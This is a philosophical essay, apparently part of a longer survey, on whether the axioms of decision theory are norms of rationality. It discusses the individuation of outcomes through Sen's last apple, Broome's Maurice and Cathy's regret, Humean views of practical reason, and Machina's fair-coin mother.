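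He concludes that it was a mistake to ask the renter to accept the principles of decision theory, because everyone with thoughts already mostly follows them. "Agents can't decide whether or not to accept the fundamental attributes of rationality", he writes, since anyone who can decide anything already has them. A person who violates the principles therefore departs from their own standards.

This is a good answer to someone who wants to reject consistency altogether, but the renter is defending a single cycle. If approximate conformity is enough for agency, the renter can keep all three preferences and still be an agent, so the conditions for agency give no reason to change any of them. Usually following a pattern also doesn't make it a person's standard. For example, someone who normally takes the bus to work makes no mistake by walking.

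Buchak's account gives Davidson a better reply, because an aim can make a departure a mistake and a habit can't. Someone trying to add up a bill needs no further reason to count a wrong total as an error. If choosing a house is an attempt to take the best means to one's ends, the renter's cycle may be an error in the same sense. This reply assumes that the renter has ends. It also assumes that the aim includes satisfying the axiom in question, but Davidson says there is no definite list of the basic principles of rationality. Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, likewise argues that there are radically different ways to understand Davidson's "constitutive ideal of rationality", and that Davidson's case against identifying types of mental event with types of physical event depends on blurring the difference between two of them.

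The constitutive argument is most convincing for a rough version of transitivity, because it would be hard to say what someone wanted if most of their preferences formed cycles. It is much weaker for independence, because Allais explained why a prudent person might violate that axiom, and even people who thought such choices irrational could understand what the person wanted.

The renter can also reply without rejecting transitivity. Davidson admits he would have trouble explaining why it is irrational to change one's preference between two houses because a third is available. Perhaps the renter sees taking the small house over the large one as a different option from taking it over the medium one. If so, the three preferences do not form a circle, and the renter has not broken the axiom.

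## What counts as the same option (from 1977)

A dinner guest would like an apple, but she takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl and it would be rude to take the last. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her behaviour is ordinary, yet the two choices together break one of the most basic conditions that economists place on consistent choice. Amartya Sen uses this case in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to argue against the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves.

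The guest breaks the condition only if taking an apple is the same option on both occasions. Similarly, Davidson's renter in the previous section could avoid a charge of circular preferences by treating the small house as a different option when the alternative changes. The axioms apply to choices only after someone has decided which options are the same, and they cannot decide that from a record of choices alone.

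### The last apple

Economists call the condition contraction consistency, or property α. It requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Call the two apples y and z. The guest takes y from {nothing, y, z}. Property α requires her to take y from {nothing, y} as well, but she takes nothing.

Anyone who chooses the top option in a fixed ranking satisfies property α, because removing other options leaves it on top. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call this requirement more basic than transitivity, since a ranking must exist before it can be transitive. The guest also violates Samuelson's weak axiom, because she reveals a preference for y over nothing on one occasion and for nothing over y on the other.

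Sen had long distrusted definitions of preference in terms of choice. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", he complained that such definitions make anyone who chooses consistently seem to maximise their own utility, whether selfish or devoted to others. In the 1993 paper he goes further and calls the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

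Savage compared his axioms with logic, but declining an apple on Monday and taking one on Tuesday don't contradict each other by themselves, as two statements can. Declining was a mistake if the guest cares only about fruit, but not if she also cares about manners. If she cared about manners and took an apple both times, she would satisfy property α but fall short of her own standards.

One can defend property α by saying that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options. That seems right, but anyone who says it accepts Sen's point, because we can only tell the two options apart if we know that the guest cares about politeness.

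Some redescriptions are more informative than others. In another of Sen's cases, a person takes the middle-sized piece of cake when there are three pieces, but takes the smallest when the largest is missing. If we describe each piece together with what it leaves for other people, the two menus have no option in common, and Baccelli and Mongin object that property α then holds only trivially. Their same objection to describing the pieces by rank seems mistaken, because the menus then share the options "largest" and "second largest". The person takes the second largest both times, which satisfies property α and lets us predict what they would take from four pieces.

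A new option can also give the chooser information. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This also violates property α. A theory like Savage's can explain the choice without a change in tastes, because the second invitation changes what the person believes about the acquaintance. The apple case is harder to explain this way, since the guest learns nothing important from the second apple.

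### Maurice's three choices

The philosopher John Broome asked how far such redescription may go. His example, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is a man called Maurice, whose preferences Buchak explains as follows:

- Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him.
- He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him.
- He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be cowardly.

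These preferences form a cycle: home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home. But staying at home is cowardly only if Maurice could have gone mountaineering. We can therefore divide "home" into two outcomes, and the cycle becomes a ranking:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

By transitivity, Maurice must now prefer "home instead of Rome" to "home instead of mountaineering". Nobody could offer him this choice, because if he took the first, he would be turning down staying home, not going to Rome. Broome calls such a preference "non-practical" because no possible choice depends on it.

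Another response is to keep the outcomes as they are and give up transitivity. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, reports Paul Anand's argument that a cycle is a logical mistake only if we assume that preferences can't change when options are added or removed. Anand compares preferences with matches between sports teams. The best team usually beats the second best, but a lower-ranked team may have the right players to beat the best. Davidson had compared preferences with lengths, which can't form a cycle. Maurice's preferences are more like the matches, because how he feels about staying at home depends on what he turns down.

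### How the axioms become empty

If we may divide "home" into separate outcomes whenever it helps, we may divide any other outcome too. We can include what the person turned down in the description of every outcome. Maurice's three choices then involve six different outcomes.

| Offer | Maurice takes | Maurice turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home instead of Rome | Rome instead of home |
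| Rome or mountaineering | Rome instead of mountaineering | Mountaineering instead of Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering instead of home | Home instead of mountaineering |

The following steps show that no pattern of choice can then break the axioms.

1. Each of the six outcomes appears in only one offer. A cycle needs outcomes that appear in at least two, so the choices contain no cycle.
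2. Give utility 1 to everything Maurice takes and utility 0 to everything he turns down. This ranks all six outcomes completely and transitively, and it agrees with all his choices.
3. Lotteries work in the same way. Describe each prize together with the lottery it came from and the lottery the person turned down. Give utility 1 to every prize in a chosen lottery and 0 to every prize in a rejected one. Each chosen lottery has an expected utility of 1, and each rejected one has 0.
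4. Any ranking by expected utility satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, as the first section showed. The choices therefore fit a ranking that obeys all four, even if they are Allais's.
5. If the person chooses differently when the same offer comes up again, add the date. At the limit, each outcome is a whole history of behaviour, and some utility function over histories fits anything the person does.

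These steps do not depend on who Maurice is or what he chose. Buchak adds that such interpretations would tell us very little, because many other utilities fit the table equally well and knowing Maurice's preference in one situation would not help us predict his choice in a slightly different one. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper raises a related objection to the claim that people always maximise utility. Piper argues that if the claim covers all behaviour, either every possible action confirms it or stating it in detail leads to a contradiction.

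### Regret and choices that nobody could offer

Savage's theorem does not allow this freedom, and Sugden uses regret to explain why. Regret theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, assumes that how someone feels about a result depends partly on what they would have had if they had chosen differently. The theory permits cycles. Suppose Cathy can choose between two of these three bets on a die:

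| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| g | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| h | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Suppose also that missing £20 feels three times as bad to Cathy as missing £10, so we can count the regret as 3 and 1. If she chooses f over g, she has a two-thirds chance of missing £10, so her expected regret is 2/3. If she chooses g over f, she has a one-third chance of missing £20, so her expected regret is 1. All the bets are worth £20 on average, so she chooses f, which has the lower expected regret. By the same calculation, she chooses g over h and h over f.

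Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can't describe this cycle. Each bet gives an equal chance of £10, £20 and £30, so all three are the same lottery, and Cathy would have to prefer that lottery to itself. In Savage's theory the bets are three different acts, and her choices break P1.

Sugden does not think Cathy is obviously irrational. Regret is a feeling, and if reason cannot criticise feelings, regret is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. If we describe her options as "f when g was available", "f when h was available" and so on, her preferences don't appear inconsistent.

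But these descriptions can't serve as outcomes in Savage's theorem, which requires that every assignment of outcomes to states be an act. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. For example, if "£10 on a wet day" is an outcome, there must be an act that produces it on dry days. The theorem also requires the person to have a preference between any two acts, and Savage defined preference by what the person would choose if offered only those two.

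The proof uses these arbitrary acts to measure utility. To find the utility of an outcome x, we compare getting x for certain with an act that gives something better if some event occurs and something worse if it doesn't. Suppose x is "£10, having missed £30", and the other act pays £30 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Someone who takes £10 instead has missed £30 only if it rains. They can't get x for certain, so we can't use this choice to measure x's utility.

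Sugden concludes that nobody can defend transitivity as a necessary part of rationality within Savage's theory. The axiom is attractive only if the outcomes include everything that matters to the person, and Savage's definition of an outcome can force us to leave some of it out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem relies on a similar assumption. The utilities in the five steps above satisfy the theorem's axioms, but they do so by also ranking "home instead of Rome" against "home instead of mountaineering" and many other pairs that nobody could offer.

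This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants the axioms to be about choices alone. If outcomes are described coarsely, people with intelligible concerns violate the axioms. If they are described finely enough to include those concerns, much of the ranking that the theorem needs has no connection with any choice. Broome accepts such non-practical preferences, but Sugden notes that Broome interprets them as judgements about how good the outcomes are overall.

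Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people rank propositions instead of acts, does not need arbitrary acts. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, applies it to Maurice. The value of "I stay at home" is the average of the values of staying at home and looking cowardly and of staying at home without looking cowardly, weighted by how likely each is if he stays. If these are worth 2 and 10, and he thinks there is a 25% chance that he would look cowardly, staying at home is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8. Maurice can rank all three propositions by how much he would welcome learning that each is true, even though he could never choose between some of them. Mamou points out that we still can't tell whether he is irrational. He may have compared the proposition worth 8 with his other options each time, or he may have compared the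 one worth 2 in one choice and the one worth 10 in the other.

A well-known defence of Savage against Allais also appeals to regret. In Savage's table of tickets, ticket 1 wins nothing under Gamble 2 or Gamble 4. On this defence, someone who loses with Gamble 2 regrets giving up a certain fortune, while someone who loses with Gamble 4 thinks they would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, the two pairs of gambles no longer match on tickets 1 to 11, so the sure-thing principle does not require the preference in one pair to match the preference in the other.

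Howard Raiffa described this move in 1968 and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975, Tversky warned that, without constraints on outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

Baccelli and Mongin, who quote both, add that the defence is incomplete. Someone who draws one of tickets 2 to 11 after choosing Gamble 1 should regret missing $5 million, so those outcomes need new labels as well. They then apply existing theories of regret and disappointment to the case and find that each either preserves the axiom or reproduces Allais's choices, but not both. Part of the reason is that someone with Cathy's kind of regret compares prizes ticket by ticket, and the two pairs of gambles involve exactly the same misses. If she preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, she would also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

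### Three rules for telling outcomes apart

To keep the axioms from becoming empty, philosophers have looked for a rule about when two outcomes are different. Buchak compares three. Broome's rule treats two outcomes as different only if a difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The rule from James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) treats them as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Philip Pettit's rule treats them as different only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

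The rules give different verdicts on people who make Maurice's three choices for different reasons.

| Person | Broome's rule | Dreier's rule | Pettit's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice, who minds looking cowardly | No cycle, if it is rational to mind | No cycle | No cycle |
| A man who hasn't noticed the pattern and doesn't care what he turns down | No cycle, if it would be rational to care | Cycle | Cycle |
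| A man who minds staying at home only when the trip he turns down has a long name | Cycle, if it is irrational to mind | No cycle | No cycle |

Dreier objects to Broome using the case of the man who hasn't noticed the pattern. Somebody could have had a good reason for these choices, but this man didn't, so he may have violated transitivity. Baccelli and Mongin agree, and they also find the word "rational" in Broome's rule ambiguous. It may mean only that a preference fits the agent's other attitudes, as declining the last apple fits a concern for politeness. Or it may mean that the concern itself is justified, in which case we would have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that dinner. Broome needs the second meaning if his rule is to count the man who minds long names as irrational.

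Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that mountaineering was the alternative to staying at home. His preferences are rational if he does, but not if he doesn't care or never noticed. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because going to Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She doesn't care what she turns down when she stays at home, so asking about that would wrongly count her as irrational. But Dreier's general rule can handle her case, since she does care whether she goes to Rome instead of staying at home or instead of mountaineering. Mamou anticipates a reply of this sort and answers that it would require people to examine too many imaginary comparisons.

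Pettit's rule comes from his view that the properties of outcomes drive people's preferences. Mamou gives the example of John, who wants to see a film but knows that going out would disappoint his mother. John is drawn to one property of the evening and put off by another. Decision theory starts from attitudes to whole outcomes, so Pettit concludes that it depends on everyday psychology to determine which outcomes are the same.

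Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is independent of Dreier's, since the properties people care about are their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. The two rules can count outcomes differently when properties cancel out. If one way of staying at home is more cowardly but also more restful than another, Maurice may be indifferent between them. Pettit would count two outcomes and Dreier one. This doesn't affect whether Maurice's preferences are transitive, because a transitive ranking treats equally good outcomes alike.

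Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's rule to the other two, though they think it is often hard to apply. We can ask a dinner guest about manners, but someone facing Allais's gambles may not understand a question about whether winning nothing is the same outcome in each. When asking is impractical, Baccelli and Mongin would use Broome's rule as a charitable guess at what the agent cares about.

### Whether a Humean can be moderate

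The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason cannot condemn a desire unless the desire involves a false judgement. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean accepts this about each preference by itself, but adds that a rational person's preferences must be consistent with one another. An extreme Humean thinks that rationality permits any pattern of preferences at all. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable:

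1. The moderate Humean says that rational preferences are transitive.
2. Anyone whose choices form a cycle can remove it by dividing the outcomes.
3. Transitivity therefore restricts choices only if rationality sometimes requires us to count two outcomes as the same, or to be indifferent between them. If Maurice must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, his cycle returns.
4. Either requirement makes it irrational to prefer one of those outcomes to the other, even if the preference is consistent with all the person's other preferences.
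5. The moderate Humean cannot accept such a requirement, because it condemns a preference for its content.
6. The moderate Humean must therefore allow any pattern of choices or accept that reason can judge what people care about.

Broome writes, in a line Mamou quotes, that the Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". If the argument is sound, coherence can't be purely formal, because a requirement to be coherent rules out no choices until we add norms about what it is rational to care about. These norms could be quite weak. A rule against caring about the length of an option's name would be enough to make some choices irrational.

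Dreier defends Humeanism, and his rule offers a way to avoid the third step, which assumes that only a requirement of rationality can limit how finely we divide outcomes. Under his rule, the person's own preferences set the limit. We can then say that the man who never noticed his cycle is inconsistent by his own standards, without saying what he ought to care about.

This reply only partly answers Broome. For any pattern of choices, some set of non-practical preferences would make it consistent, so rationality still permits every pattern to somebody. But a person who lacks those preferences may be irrational to choose that way, just as people can contradict themselves even though almost any belief is consistent with some set of other beliefs. The moderate Humean can therefore keep transitivity as a real requirement, though it now applies to choices together with attitudes that no choice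 could reveal.

Mamou replies instead that Broome expects too much of decision theory. Whoever describes a decision problem assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about, and preferences satisfy or violate the axioms only relative to that description. Maurice may say that "home" is one outcome or that it is two, but he can't say that both descriptions are complete. He is irrational on the first description but not on the second. Moderate Humeanism doesn't specify which description is right, so on Mamou's account it neither accepts nor rejects Broome's limits.

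The same assumption is present even where the options look identical. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certain death of 400. The two pairs of options have the same results, but Mamou notes that calling the answers inconsistent assumes that "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome for the person choosing.

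Mamou wants a separate theory to determine which descriptions are acceptable, and concedes that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there. This only defers Broome's question. The separate theory will resemble Dreier's or Pettit's rule if it relies on what the agent cares about, and Broome's if it relies on what the agent should care about.

### What an observer of choices can still say

Suppose an observer has a complete record of someone's choices and the menus they chose from. Under Broome's rule, the observer can look for violations of the axioms without knowing anything about the person's mind, but needs a list of the differences that it is rational to care about. With that list, the axioms are no longer free of norms. Under Dreier's rule, the observer needs the person's preferences between options that nobody could offer together. The record can't contain those preferences, so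 the observer has to ask the person.

Pettit's rule gives choices a larger role. If the guest also leaves the last biscuit and the last slice of cake, politeness becomes a good explanation of why she left the apple. But an observer who uses her choices as evidence of what she cares about must assume that she cares about the same things from one meal to the next.

A formal model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss, makes the additional information explicit by adding a function that lists the options a norm forbids on each menu. The person chooses among the rest. With one apple in the bowl, the norm forbids taking it. With two, it permits taking either. The guest no longer violates Property α once it is restated for permitted options. The restated property still constrains choice, since a guest who takes y from a bowl of three apples must also take y from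 a bowl of two. But the function is an input to the model, and the choices alone do not supply it.

Economists can also stipulate that outcomes are sums of money and predict that people's choices between acts with those outcomes will satisfy Savage's axioms. This prediction is purely descriptive, and Cathy's choices would refute it. Schwarz suggests keeping the richer outcomes and the ordinary expected utility rule but restricting the utility function, for instance by assuming that regret always grows with the sum missed. Schwarz reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this approach "utterly unpractical" for regret. Veit would decide whether to assume transitivity based on each model's purpose.

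Economists who stipulate what counts as the same option can still read the axioms as descriptive, because they can choose the description that predicts best without saying what anyone should care about. But they aren't entitled to call Cathy irrational when the prediction fails, since the mistake may be in describing her outcomes only as money.

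## Whether the axioms need ends and whether they restrict them (from 1986)

An economist would have to name a standard that Cathy fails to meet in order to call her irrational. The charge is usually that her choices serve her own ends poorly. Arguments about this often conflate the claim that the axioms apply only to a being that has ends with the claim that the axioms limit what those ends can be.

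Whether a rule needs ends and whether it restricts them are separate questions, as two rules for walkers show. "Take the shortest route to your destination" applies only to someone who has a destination, but it allows any destination. "Never pass the same place twice" applies even to someone wandering without one, but it forbids a stroll up the road and back, which may be what the walker wanted.

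The theorem does not need an agent with ends, since the proof in the first section would also work for a ranking of meaningless symbols. Ends matter once somebody says that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. Hoffmann (2009), in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, discusses the principle that people should take the means to their ends. The principle applies only to people who have ends, but it does not require any particular end, such as wealth. Hoffmann also observes that economists who equate preferences with choices erase the difference between means and ends, because whatever a person chooses then counts as an end. On that definition nobody can choose a poor means. Hoffmann argues that economists still rely on the difference when they explain behaviour as rational.

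### Instrumental reason or formal consistency

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that people have reason to accept moral constraints even if they take no interest in one another's welfare. He therefore needed an account of reason with no morality built into it, and used expected utility theory. Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, describes this as the view that the theory implements the idea that reason's only role is instrumental.

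The idea is usually attributed to Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Sugden sets out a modern argument for it, based on a difference between beliefs and desires. People should give up a belief that does not fit the world, because it is false, but they may try to change the world to fit a desire that is merely unsatisfied. On this view, an act is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief, such as a mistaken belief that the act is the best way to get what one wants.

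Gauthier asked for somewhat more than this. He thought people reveal their preferences both in what they choose and in what they say about their attitudes, and he wanted the two to agree and to remain stable after experience and reflection. Someone who says her health matters more to her than smoking, but keeps smoking, fails this test before the question arises whether she is taking suitable means.

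Hampton contrasts Gauthier's reading with Savage's, on which the theory describes the form of good reasoning and is not instrumental at all. Sugden explains why Savage is hard to read as a follower of Hume. Savage starts with patterns of choice rather than with desires and beliefs. He calls some patterns inconsistent without mentioning the chooser's state of mind, and derives utilities and probabilities from the consistent ones.

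Hampton thinks that the theory fails as an account of reason. A later chapter of hers, *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), contains an argument against the instrumental reading that goes roughly like this:

1. A theory of instrumental reason takes a person's ends as given and evaluates only the means.
2. A person with several ends needs a "global" theory, which explains how to satisfy one preference when others are also at stake.
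3. Expected utility theory is a candidate for this global theory.
4. Some violations of its axioms seem entirely reasonable.
5. The theory therefore fails as an account of how people ought to satisfy their preferences.

Hampton argues that expected utility theory is "too consequentialist". In moral philosophy, consequentialists justify acts by their results, while their opponents think other things matter too, such as whether the act breaks a promise. Hampton holds that the theory has the same structure as a consequentialist morality.

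Reasonable violations are also a problem for Savage's reading. If the axioms describe only a form, someone has to explain why good reasoning must take that form, and Savage admitted he had little to say about this. Both objections depend on the fourth step. A defender can reply that the violators are mistaken or that we have misdescribed their outcomes. These replies are more convincing for some axioms than for others.

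### Completeness and Jane's long shot

Sugden imagines Jane, who must choose between £10 for certain and a 1 in 1,024 chance of £15,000, which she wins if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She wants the £15,000 very much but would probably not get it, and she wants the certain £10 only a little. She can't see how to balance these thoughts and doesn't know which option she prefers.

Savage's theory can describe Jane only as indifferent between the long shot and a certain £10. But suppose we raise the certain sum to £10.01 and she still doesn't know which she prefers. If she is indifferent in both cases, then by transitivity she must be indifferent between £10 and £10.01, yet she prefers £10.01.

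Jane still has to choose. Suppose she takes the long shot and explains that the wording of the offer made it stand out. With other wording she would have taken the £10. She offers this only as an account of what happened, not as a reason. Sugden thinks a Humean has no grounds to call her irrational. She has no false beliefs and has made nothing like an error of logic. Her desires do not give her enough information to work out what to do, and whether a person's desires give enough is a fact of psychology. Sugden compares reason to a technique of operations research, which is useful only for problems with the right structure.

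Jane's failure to rank the two options frustrates none of her ends, because either option gets her something she wants and she judges neither to be better. Completeness allows her to want both a large prize and a guaranteed one, but it requires a rate of exchange between the two desires.

Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, reports an argument by the economist Michael Mandler that rationality can justify completeness on one meaning of "preference" and transitivity on another, but never both on the same meaning. If preferences are choices, they are complete, because a person will take one of two options when refusing both would leave them with something much worse. But a forced choice need not express a judgement about which option is better for the person, and the usual defence of transitivity, the money pump, depends on preferences being such judgements. An economist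 might say that Jane's preferences are complete because we can make her choose, but we have no reason to expect her forced choices to be transitive.

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, adds that the theorems require a complete ranking of infinitely many options. For example, any two lotteries have infinitely many mixtures. Each preference takes up some of a person's limited mental capacity, so nobody could have infinitely many, and people can't have a duty to do the impossible.

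Many theorists therefore ask only that a person's preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent set. In Jane's case, some extensions would put the long shot above £10.01 and others would put it below £10, but all of them would put £10.01 above £10. Suppose she may take any option that comes top in at least one extension. With all three on offer, she may take the long shot or the £10.01, but not the £10, because taking the £10 would mean giving up a penny she wants in return for nothing. The weaker requirement keeps the part of completeness that serves her ends, though she no longer has a single utility function.

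### Choices that no single set of reasons could determine

Sugden tentatively suggests another reading of Savage, in which completeness is an ideal of rationality. On this reading, a choice is rational if the chooser can give reasons that identify that option as the one to take, and making the choice commits the chooser to those reasons. Two choices are inconsistent if no single set of reasons could determine both.

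A landlord who turns down one tenant for having a dog and then accepts another with a dog has been inconsistent if owning a dog was the whole reason for the refusal. If the second dog is a guide dog, a single set of reasons may support both decisions. This account does not require the landlord to have any particular end or depend on any theory of motivation. It explains how two decisions can conflict. Savage needed such an explanation, and Hume's account does not provide one.

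On this account, a person prefers x to y if the reasons they are committed to imply choosing x over y. So a gap in someone's preferences is a choice they would make without reasons. Sugden would call such a choice non-rational rather than irrational. He connects the ideal of having reasons for every choice with autonomy, which for Immanuel Kant means acting on principles one has imposed on oneself. Jane falls short of this ideal because her choice depends on how the offer is worded. Sugden leaves open whether anyone could attain it.

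Since the proposal sets no limit on what can be a reason, it faces the previous section's difficulty about redescribing outcomes. The landlord could cite the day of the week as a reason, and then one set of reasons would determine both decisions. The ideal also doesn't make completeness an instrumental demand, because autonomy is one more thing a person may or may not care about. Jane could decide that working out an exchange rate between her desires isn't worth the trouble.

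### Whether a Humean can fault a cycle

For a Humean, desires can't be inconsistent with one another in the way beliefs can. Sugden notes that a Humean who wants to call circular preferences irrational must therefore trace them to inconsistent beliefs. This is easy when, for example, a man's only end is money. If he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he must believe that A pays more than B, B more than C and C more than A, which can't all be true.

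A person with several ends can have a cycle without any false belief. Suppose a renter cares about rent, commuting time and quiet, and ranks three flats like this:

| | Rent | Commute | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Best | Second | Worst |
| Flat B | Worst | Best | Second |
| Flat C | Second | Worst | Best |

She takes whichever flat is better on two of the three counts, so she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Her beliefs about the flats are all true, and each choice gets her more of two things she wants and less of a third. If we take her ends as given, we have no basis for calling any of the three choices a mistake. Someone who objects to her method of combining the ends is criticizing how she weighs them, and a strict Humean has no standard for judging that.

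Dreier hopes to give the Humean such a standard. He argues in *Rational preference* that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must be a very large part of their account of it. Humeans don't tell people which ends to have, so most of their advice must be about how to act on the ends people already have, including when those ends compete. Dreier's rule for telling outcomes apart, described in the previous section, lets him fault a cycle of preferences by the person's own attitudes, much as we can find a contradiction in someone's beliefs without knowing which of them are false.

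An argument that Humeans themselves use counts against the comparison with belief. Contradictory beliefs are a problem because the world cannot fit all of them. But the renter can act on each of her preferences when only two flats are on offer, taking B over A, C over B, and A over C. She is stuck only if all three flats are available, because she then prefers some other flat to whichever one she takes. Jane was stuck too, and we found no fault with her ends or her means.

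A weaker demand is easier to defend. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has proposed, as Thoma explains, that instrumental rationality evaluates whole series of choices. Barring surprises, an agent should not end up with something she considers to be in a worse category than what she could have had. If the renter considers all three flats decent, her cycle does not break this rule. It would if she ended up in a damp basement that is worse than all of them on every count. Transitivity is a purely instrumental demand only for someone whose ends reduce to a single quantity, like the man who cares only about money.

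### Continuity and ends that admit no trade-off

A mother who will not accept even the smallest added risk to her child's life for money violates continuity in the same way as the agent in the first section who rejects every lottery with a chance of death.

She prefers whichever option gives her child the better chance of survival and, if the chances are equal, whichever has the higher expected amount of money. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. It also serves her ends as she has ordered them. To satisfy continuity, she would have to accept a worse means to what she most wants.

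The reply that people will cross a street to pick up $10 shows at most that few people have an end like the mother's. Her end would also mean that money hardly ever affected her choices, since almost everything she does slightly changes her child's risk. She might give up the end once she noticed this, but if she keeps it, she makes no mistake about means.

Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, argues that expected utility theory lets us withhold "nothing at all" from the stakes. For each thing, there are odds at which the agent must be willing to gamble it. Continuity therefore excludes ends that have absolute priority over others. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) finds compelling money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, but not for continuity.

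### Independence and the parent's coin

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina gave the best-known case of an end that conflicts with independence. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either one outright.

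Let A be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat, and B the outcome in which Benjamin does. The mother is indifferent between A and B, so independence lets us mix each of them equally with B:

½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½B = B.

The left side is the coin toss and the right side is giving Benjamin the treat, so independence requires the mother to be indifferent between the two.

She has a good reason not to be, since only the toss gives both children a fair chance. In Machina's continuation of the story, Abigail wins the toss and Benjamin asks for another, since his mother has said that she prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat outright. She answers that he has had his chance. She still cares about the risk that Benjamin has already borne, so an observer who considers only what can still happen will miss her reason for refusing.

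One could add the toss to the outcomes, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail gets the treat". As with Maurice's trips, the theorem would then require her to rank options that nobody could offer, such as a guarantee that Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss. If the outcomes record only who gets the treat, independence excludes her concern for fairness. Hampton's charge of consequentialism suggests that the theory cannot accommodate this kind of concern.

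Independence implies a weaker principle that is easier to defend. Replacing an outcome in a lottery with one that is at least as good never makes the lottery worse. Someone who cares only about outcomes and violates this principle gives up a chance of something better and gets nothing for it. Independence also applies this principle when the things exchanged are themselves lotteries. Allais's choices satisfy the principle for outcomes but not its extension to lotteries.

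The mother violates even the principle for outcomes, which shows that she cares about more than who gets the treat. The principle is a sound instrumental demand on people whose ends concern only the outcomes as described. Extending it to lotteries requires assuming that people have no ends concerning the lotteries themselves, such as fairness or certainty. Thoma questions this assumption in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), asking whether people's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define their ends or whether people value prospects only for what they may lead to. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality permits more than expected utility theory does.

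### Satisfying the axioms without serving one's ends

A person might also satisfy every axiom and still choose poor means. Thalos argues for this with a story from Samuelson, who offered a colleague a bet on a fair coin, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. One bet is worth $50 on average and loses half the time, while a hundred are worth $5,000 on average, with about one chance in 2,300 of losing money overall.

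Samuelson held that these answers were inconsistent. Suppose someone would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the last one lowers that person's expected utility, so a hundred tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

Thalos objects that the colleague may want to commit to all hundred bets at once and evaluate the total. The argument just given covers this case too, since it does not depend on being able to stop. Thalos's better objection is that the theory evaluates each choice separately, without considering how that choice will combine with the person's other choices. For example, someone deciding whether to skip brushing their teeth tonight should consider how that will affect the habit.

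If the colleague wanted to be richer in the long run and could expect many similar bets, refusing each one would be a poor strategy. Yet he could refuse them all and satisfy the axioms at every moment. A defender of the axioms can reply that the colleague should apply the theory once, to a plan for all the bets. That is good advice, but the axioms don't tell him how much of his life to include in a single decision.

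### Korsgaard on why anyone should take the means

The argument so far has assumed that people ought to take the means to their ends. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that most philosophers find this requirement uncontroversial and have said little about what justifies it. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues against the Humean view that it is the only requirement of practical reason.

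A norm has to be something people can break. Suppose a man wants to be rid of his toothache, knows that only a dentist can help, and stays at home because he is afraid of the drill. If his end is whatever he wants most when he acts, then his end is to avoid the drill, and staying at home is an effective means to it. On this view of ends, nobody fails to take the means, so the instrumental principle merely describes what people do.

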